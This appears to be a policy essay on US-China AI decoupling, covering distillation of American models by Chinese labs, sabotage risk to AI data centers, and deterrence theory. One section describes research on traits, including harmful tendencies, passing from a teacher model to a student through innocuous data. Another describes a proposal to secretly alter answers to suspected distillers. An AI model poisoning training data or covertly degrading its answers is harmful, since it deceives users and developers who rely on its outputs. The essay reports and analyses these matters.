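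Chinese researchers' own papers are harder to dismiss. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents. In one from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explained how it had trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples. To make them, the team picked out roughly 5,000 answers that o1, an OpenAI model, had written and had a second OpenAI model translate them. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

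The documents show that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models, but not how much of their progress comes from doing so. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Z.AI's recent troubles support both views. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, which suggests that the American models' answers were important. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that month and says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size, which would be a gain from engineering.

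If Chinese hackers took Claude offline, Chinese laboratories might lose a source of training data. The effect would be gradual, as it is for an American company that has downloaded Kimi. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once. The Chinese team can then reuse the answer. A week's outage would therefore do the laboratories little harm, especially if they could still question OpenAI's or Google's models. Permanently losing all American models would be more serious, since the laboratories would have to develop new skills themselves or pay people to write the examples.

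### Traits that pass from model to model

Distillation could also carry flaws from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers that did not mention animals. A "student" model trained on those numbers then named owls as its favorite animal much more often. Harmful tendencies also passed through seemingly innocent data, even after the researchers filtered it.

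The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. If a Chinese laboratory trains its own base model, that model is therefore unlikely to pick up a hidden trait from Claude in this way, though it could still learn ordinary mistakes in Claude's answers. The danger is greater within one family of models. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, so a poisoned model could pass its flaw to successors even if the developer checked the training text.

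Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. Its article reports no experiment to support this, but the claim is plausible because a laboratory that wants coding skills has no reason to collect examples of refusals.

*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies advised AI companies to alter their answers subtly, without telling the user, when the companies are confident that a request is part of a malicious distillation campaign. This is close to deliberate poisoning. If a Chinese laboratory trained on the altered answers, its next model might be worse. If it published that model, American companies that built on it would inherit the defects. This would be very mild sabotage, but the blowback would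 follow the same route as after a serious attack.

The Chinese laboratories might catch the altered answers first. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the laboratories already use sophisticated methods to evaluate answers and detect such countermeasures. American customers could also receive bad answers by mistake. Zhou reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its detection system below 0.1 percent. If a company received 10 million legitimate requests a day, that rate would allow up to 10,000 mistakes a day.

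Anthropic has already met resistance to hidden safeguards. According to WinBuzzer (2026), it apologized in June 2026 for the "wrong trade-off" in its Claude Fable 5 model and promised to visibly route suspected distillation requests to an older model. Honest customers would have the same objection to secretly altered answers, which the agencies suggested three months later.

### Bans on models and limits on access

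American restrictions on Chinese models began small. According to the Internet Governance Project, after DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, the University System of Georgia banned it and a US lawmaker proposed an act to "decouple" American AI from China's. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 started a wider debate over a national ban. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*, attributes the debate to Chinese models' growing use abroad and Washington's concern about China's progress.

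By mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from general commercial use, but Zhou describes two proposals in Congress to keep them out of government. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying the models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defense bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. That prohibition would also cover models substantially derived from those companies' models through further training or distillation.

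Both proposals could affect American products as well as Chinese ones. Under the Senate's wording, Harvey probably could not sell Tenet to the Defense Department, because Harvey made it by further training K3's weights. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a harder case because Kimi K2.5 generated only some of its training text. Zhou expects that companies with government customers may avoid Chinese models even for non-government work, which would reduce American losses from an attack on a Chinese laboratory.

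American laboratories have been making it harder to train competing models on their models' outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic now prevents many customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning, because distillers used such edits to extract it. According to Zhou, the company says its recent measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. If these figures are right, Chinese laboratories have much less to lose from an attack on Anthropic than they did in February.

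China's Commerce Ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. These would be retaliation for US restrictions, and Beijing could impose them without any cyberattack.

If a ban applied only to government, the people who order an attack would mostly not be the ones who bear the losses. If American operators secretly poisoned a Kimi model, the Defense Department would not be running it, but programmers might be using a product built on it. The blowback would restrain the operators' superiors only if they cared about those programmers.

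## Whether less blowback makes attacks more likely

Governments have sometimes dropped an attack because it would have hurt their own economy, though the Defense Department may not care about a programmer's coding tool. China's refusal to dump its dollars in 2009 was a peacetime case. Vassallo's *Economic Interdependence Will Not Deter U.S.-China War* describes a wartime one. Between 1890 and 1913, Britain's exports to Germany doubled and its imports from Germany tripled. British planners meant to use those ties to cripple the German economy as soon as war began, and the Cabinet authorized the Admiralty in advance to do so. But in August 1914 ministers feared that the plan would worsen a financial crisis at home, and influential businesses objected. The government scrapped the plan and nearly gave up on a blockade as well.

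This is good evidence that planners count losses at home, because Britain was already at war and faced whatever Germany could do to it. But fear of blowback only changed how Britain fought. Britain sent an army to France, which the economic plan was meant to make unnecessary. Vassallo concludes that close ties can make war more likely, because a president who can't impose sanctions without hurting American companies may turn to the military instead.

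### Pearl Harbor and the fear of being cut off

Decoupling can also give a rival a new reason to attack. Japan bombed Pearl Harbor in 1941 despite its trade with the United States. Nye thinks the American embargo on exports to Japan was part of the cause, because it made Japanese leaders fear that their country would be strangled unless they took a great risk.

The political scientist Dale Copeland developed a general theory along these lines in *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argues that leaders care less about how much their country trades now than about how much they expect it to trade in the future. Snyder (2015) writes in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* that Copeland's theory also considers whether leaders think trade will benefit them or make them vulnerable.

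Copeland defended the theory in a debate with reviewers, published as *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). A country might produce 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the country has specialized and now lacks industries it needs. Its dependence is 25 units, the 10 it gains from trade plus the 15 it would lose while adjusting. As long as leaders expect the trade to continue, those 25 units are a reason to keep the peace. If they expect to be cut off whether or not they fight, war may look better than waiting.

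One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that the country could recover by rebuilding its industries. Copeland replied that its rivals would keep growing in the meantime, so a country that got back to its original level of 100 after five years would still be behind if they had reached 120 or 130.

Chinese AI companies face a similar problem. Nvidia's chips let them advance faster than they could with Chinese chips alone. If they lost access, those that built their software around CUDA would fall behind for a while as American laboratories kept advancing. If Copeland is right, the most dangerous time is the middle of decoupling, when China expects to lose American chips but can't yet replace them. Once Huawei can supply everything, China will no longer fear a cutoff or be restrained by its dependence on American chips.

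Japan was in a worse position than China is, though. It could replace American oil only by conquest, and crippling the American fleet gave it time to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia. China already makes a large share of its own AI chips, and wrecking an American data center would not give it more chips. Japan also tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 before it moved toward war in late November, according to Copeland. Beijing has been slow to let its companies import the H200 chips that Washington now allows, which suggests that it does not fear being cut off.

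Copeland's evidence also leaves out peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border. He examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 percent of the cases, but Benjamin Fordham points out in the roundtable that every period ended in a crisis or a war. We therefore can't use his figure to estimate how often leaders who expect to lose trade go on to attack. The chip controls may be a case in which they don't, since no Chinese sabotage of American AI has come to light more than four years after the first controls.

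### Shared production and the threat of sanctions

Christensen argues the opposite, citing long periods of peace. In 1993 the political scientist Aaron Friedberg called East Asia "ripe for rivalry", with its territorial disputes, old hatreds and thin economic ties. Its countries have since built many products together, and when Christensen wrote in 2023, they had not fought a war with each other since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. But the first 14 years of that peace came before Friedberg wrote, so shared production can explain only part of it.

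Christensen's more direct evidence is that by 2023 China apparently had not sold Russia many weapons, even though Xi Jinping had strong reasons to do so after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Christensen credits the threat of sanctions. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had warned that Washington could cripple whole Chinese industries, and China's ordinary chip factories still needed American equipment.

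Those sanctions would have been retaliation, but they could hurt China only because it still bought American goods. Decoupling can therefore reduce S and also part of R in the rule for deciding whether to attack. The rest of R, including missiles and hackers, doesn't depend on trade.

Christensen draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat can change a rival's behavior only if the rival believes it will escape punishment by behaving well. The controls on advanced chips apply whatever China does, so Washington can't threaten to impose them after an attack on a data center. It can threaten to withhold only what it still sells. If the controls spread to most of the economy, Beijing may conclude that it will lose American trade anyway and has nothing to gain from restraint.

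### Retaliation without trade

The threat of retaliation can also deter an enemy that has no trade to lose. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against the Chinese, but Germany never used them against Britain or the United States. Nye attributes the difference to the threat of retaliation. Germany had stopped trading with both countries by then, so blowback through trade can't explain why it held back.

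Cyberattacks are harder to punish because the attacker can hide. Even when the United States has struck back at hackers, the results have been doubtful. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (2022), Stefan Soesanto, a cyber defense researcher at ETH Zürich, describes two examples. US Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization, around the 2018 elections and Trickbot, a criminal network, before the 2020 elections, but both recovered. Soesanto can't tell from the public evidence whether the operations deterred anyone or merely made enemies.

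These were small operations against minor opponents, and Washington would have harsher options if someone destroyed a large data center. Nye quotes Jon Lindsay, another scholar of cyber conflict, who thinks that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". If Lindsay is right, threats of retaliation should be better at preventing the destruction of a data center than at preventing someone from planting a hidden fault in a training run. Decoupling would matter most for medium-sized attacks, where retaliation is uncertain and blowback can be large.

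### Chinese malware in American infrastructure

Close economic ties have not stopped China from preparing to sabotage the United States. Trade between the two countries was worth more than $700 billion in 2022, at or near a record, according to Christensen. Nye mentions reports of Chinese malware in the American power grid since 2011. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water companies and had been inside some of their networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, which China denied.

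However, China loses no trade by hiding malware in a power company, though it would if it used the malware to cause a blackout. So the intrusions are compatible with Nye's view that entanglement restrains China from attacking the grid. It is also hard to tell in advance whether intruders have come to spy or to destroy, and Nye wonders whether they meant some of the malware to be found, as a warning against American attacks.

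Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, thinks that in peacetime China's interest in stable trade and diplomacy generally outweighs anything it could gain from digital sabotage (*U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, 2022). On the brink of war, he thinks, China might try to paralyze American forces by attacking the commercial networks they use, or to frighten civilians by shutting off power or banking. He expects an attack on civilians to cause serious blowback, because it would damage China's economy and turn its technology companies into international pariahs. But in a major crisis, Beijing might accept those consequences as less dangerous than open force.

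Beijing can force Chinese companies that supply equipment to the United States to hand over any privileged access they have to American systems. Bateman writes that interdependence therefore gives Beijing additional means of sabotage, "though perhaps lower motivation". Decoupling would reduce those means but perhaps increase the motivation.

Bateman would have the United States restrict Chinese products only where sabotage could decide a military operation or endanger enough civilians to sway American leaders. Most cyberattacks on infrastructure use remote hacking, which needs no help from a supplier, and built-in backdoors are rare. China could also cut undersea cables or send agents to damage equipment. Bateman approves of a 2020 rule against Chinese equipment in the parts of the power grid that serve critical military sites. Some large transformers there would take more than twenty months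 to replace.

The same reasoning applies to American attacks on Chinese AI. When a Chinese data center replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, American hackers lose any help that Nvidia could have given them, willingly or not. An attack then does less harm to American companies but may also be harder to carry out. If Bateman is right that hackers seldom need a supplier's help, losing it would matter less than the lower blowback.

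### What cyber espionage says about sabotage

Soesanto rejects deterrence by entanglement more firmly than Bateman. He finds no example in cyberspace that supports it and gives four counterexamples. Allies with close ties spy on each other, as documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed. Chinese hackers kept stealing American companies' secrets after Xi Jinping promised President Obama in 2015 that China would not do so for commercial gain. North Korean hackers targeted security researchers in China, a treaty ally whose trade their government needs to survive. In 2017 someone installed malware called Triton at a Saudi oil refinery, where it could disable the systems that prevent accidents. The security company FireEye traced the activity to a Russian government institute, although Russia was seeking closer ties with Saudi Arabia at the time.

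The first three examples are espionage, and Triton is the only sabotage. Triton shows that a government may endanger a country whose friendship it wants. But Russia and Saudi Arabia were much less closely tied than China and the United States, and a fire at one refinery would have done Russia little direct harm. Nye concedes that precise attacks on minor targets may cause little blowback, so Triton fits his theory better than Soesanto suggests.

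*Who spies on whom* (Akoto, 2024), a statistical study of trade and hacking, finds that economic espionage is most common between countries that make similar products. These countries compete in the same industries, so each has secrets the other can use. In Asia Times, Akoto gives the example of the American solar panel maker SolarWorld. Hackers stole its trade secrets in 2012, and Chinese companies then developed competing products. Akoto thinks decoupling won't end such rivalry and may push Chinese intelligence agencies to steal what China can't buy.

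Akoto's earlier study, *International trade and cyber conflict* (2021), complicates this. It found fewer state cyberattacks where two countries sold each other goods from the same industry, and more where they exchanged goods from different industries. This is compatible with his later finding, because two countries can make the same goods without selling them to each other. The United States and China are moving toward that situation in AI chips. Both studies would then suggest more hacking, though Akoto found that the effect of trade changes with its share of the total.

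Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, found that countries under export sanctions were more likely to spy on the countries that had imposed them. Their 747,716 observations cover pairs of countries from 2001 to 2020, with a separate observation each year for each direction, since China may spy on the United States more than the United States spies on China. Because espionage can also provoke sanctions, they used a statistical method designed to separate the two effects. They also accounted for rivalry and for whether both countries were democracies.

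These findings make it plausible that chip controls increase espionage, but they provide much less evidence about sabotage. If Chinese hackers can copy an American laboratory's methods every month, wrecking the laboratory would destroy their source. Export controls could therefore give China a reason to leave American laboratories running, because the controls make them more valuable to steal from.

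Espionage also carries less risk than sabotage. Copying files doesn't interrupt service for the thief's own companies, and governments rarely respond to spying with force. A state that regularly steals secrets may therefore still hesitate to cause a blackout. The evidence applies best to the first stage of an attack, breaking in, since a hacker who gains access to copy files may be able to delete or alter them later. By encouraging espionage, decoupling could give China more chances to sabotage American AI without making it any more willing to do so.

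### How attackers differ

Decoupling changes the position of China and the United States, but it has little effect on states that never had close ties to American AI.

| Attacker and target | What the attacker's side could lose | Effect of decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| China attacks American AI | Nvidia chips for training, rented computing, American models to learn from | Removes much of the loss |
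| United States attacks Chinese AI | A few chip sales, new versions of open-weight models | Small for chips, larger if companies stop using Chinese models |
| Russia attacks American AI | Little, because of sanctions | Almost none |
| Iran attacks American AI | Little, apart from trade with countries that host data centers | Almost none |
| North Korea attacks American AI | Almost nothing of its own, but perhaps China's goodwill | Small and indirect |

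The United States has already lost most of the chip sales that might have discouraged it from attacking, so further decoupling would mainly weaken China's restraint. The losses China would still suffer from blowback would fall on its leading AI companies, which matter to Beijing because it hopes to catch up through them.

North Korea could become slightly more dangerous if Chinese companies stopped using American clouds. Its WannaCry worm did damage in China, which gave the Chinese government its own reason to want North Korean hackers under control. It would have less reason to object to an attack on clouds that Chinese companies didn't use. But the hackers continued after WannaCry, so Chinese displeasure may never have restrained them much.

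These states have attacked before. Nye lists North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and a 2012 attack, which many blamed on Iran, that destroyed some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. But having little to lose isn't enough to make a state a regular attacker. In *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026), American University summarizes Akoto's argument that states sustain such operations only after they have paid large fixed costs and built up technical and organizational skill. Russia, Iran and North Korea have made that investment, so their next attack costs them relatively little, whatever happens between the US and China.

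### Who counts the losses

Even large potential losses restrain a country only if someone in its government notices them. Fordham makes this objection to Copeland, who plays down domestic politics. Trade mostly benefits private businesses, so a theory in which it restrains leaders has to explain why leaders would care about those businesses' losses. They might care because the losses weaken the whole economy or the armed forces, or because the businesses have political influence.

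Companies and agencies can do little to stop an operation that is kept secret from them. Jensen Huang could campaign against export controls because the government announced them, and British businesses in 1914 could defend their interests because they saw what the government was doing to them. But neither Huang nor the head of a start-up that uses Kimi can object to a plan to sabotage Moonshot, because they won't hear of it until afterward. Even the Commerce Department, which knows more about these companies than the military does, might not learn of the plan in time. In China, companies have less freedom to complain in public, but a central bank or economic ministry that hears of an operation can still object, as the central bank did in 2009.

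Officials in the same government may also disagree about the danger. Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry could judge the same risk very differently. A former American intelligence official said the Triton attack didn't match her understanding of Russia's aims in Saudi Arabia. The operators may have given little thought to the diplomats, though nobody outside Russia knows who approved the attack.

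Leaders who do care about their companies may not know how exposed those companies are. ByteDance rents chips through a Singaporean subsidiary, start-ups don't always say whose model they use, and Chinese companies have reason to hide smuggled chips from Beijing. The new American rule on remote access will give Washington more information about data centers, but not about models or shared software. Bateman recommends that the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security map where critical American systems depend on Chinese products. He wants the map for defense, but it could also help officials see which of their own attacks would hurt Americans.

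Ignorance can also make officials too cautious. They may assume the economies are still as closely tied as they were ten years ago, and hold back from an attack to protect sales that no longer exist. This restraint could last at least until someone updates the estimate of blowback.

### The price of each policy

Governments could try to preserve some dependence. Christensen would keep controls on military technology narrow and leave most other trade alone. Vassallo would make China depend more on the United States than the United States does on China, by selling it more energy and food and encouraging Chinese citizens to hold dollar assets that the US Treasury can freeze. Unlike Thompson's proposal to let Huawei buy chips from TSMC, neither plan requires selling China better AI hardware.

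But an attack on a data center wouldn't interrupt trade in goods like soybeans, so ties outside AI would cause little blowback unless the attack damaged the wider economy. They would mostly allow Washington to retaliate. Chinese leaders would also see that Washington meant to use their dependence against them, which in Copeland's theory is a reason to fear trade instead of valuing it. Ties within AI restrain attacks more directly but have more drawbacks. Chips sold to China strengthen its AI, and shared suppliers give saboteurs a way in. Beijing can also refuse to buy the chips.

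The alternative is to separate fully and harden defenses. Separation can cause harm even in a small market. In March 2020 Congress ordered American telephone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, but took nine months to provide the money. Two small carriers shut down in the meantime, according to Bateman. Freymann warns in *The Case for “Avalanche Decoupling” From China* that cutting all economic ties with China at once would be "a costly and dangerous gamble" even if China had attacked American bases.

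Separation can also make each side more suspicious of the other. Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, describes a spiral of this kind. Beijing tightened its control over data because it feared foreign subversion. Washington saw this as a threat and pushed Chinese companies out of American networks. Beijing took that as hostile and built alternatives. Ziyuan Wang, who teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, presents China's first steps as defensive. American officials would dispute that, but the spiral doesn't depend on who started it.

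An AI company can harden its systems without separating from other countries' technology. It can keep spare computing power, store copies of its models in several places and check its training data for tampering. These measures reduce what any attacker gains, including North Korea or Iran, and they also help after accidents. Nye thinks resilience can deter an attacker who knows about it, and suggests that Japan might have judged Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States would recover. The measures cost money and slow research, and the best military hackers will still get through some defenses.

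Finally, governments can rely on agreements and threats. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American and Chinese experts supported limits on attacking certain civilian targets in peacetime. Nye thinks rules about targets are more practical than rules about weapons, because nobody can verify that a country has no malicious code. A similar rule could protect civilian AI data centers. It would protect training runs less, because the victim may never be sure that a fault was deliberate.

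The agreement between Obama and Xi that same year is a discouraging precedent. American indictments and the threat of sanctions helped bring it about, but about a month later, hackers whom American prosecutors tied to the Chinese government broke into an aircraft servicing company. Soesanto considers the agreement to have been dead by November 2018. A promise not to sabotage AI might hold better than a promise not to steal, because governments want to steal more often than they want to sabotage, but a country that relied on it would be exposed if it were broken.

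Threats to retaliate have to be credible, and sometimes a government has to carry them out, which risks a larger conflict. Proving who was responsible can also require a government to reveal how it gathers intelligence. After the Sony attack, the US government was reluctant to reveal how it knew that North Korea was to blame, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. The doubts faded after a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, but North Korea also learned from the leak where to look for them.
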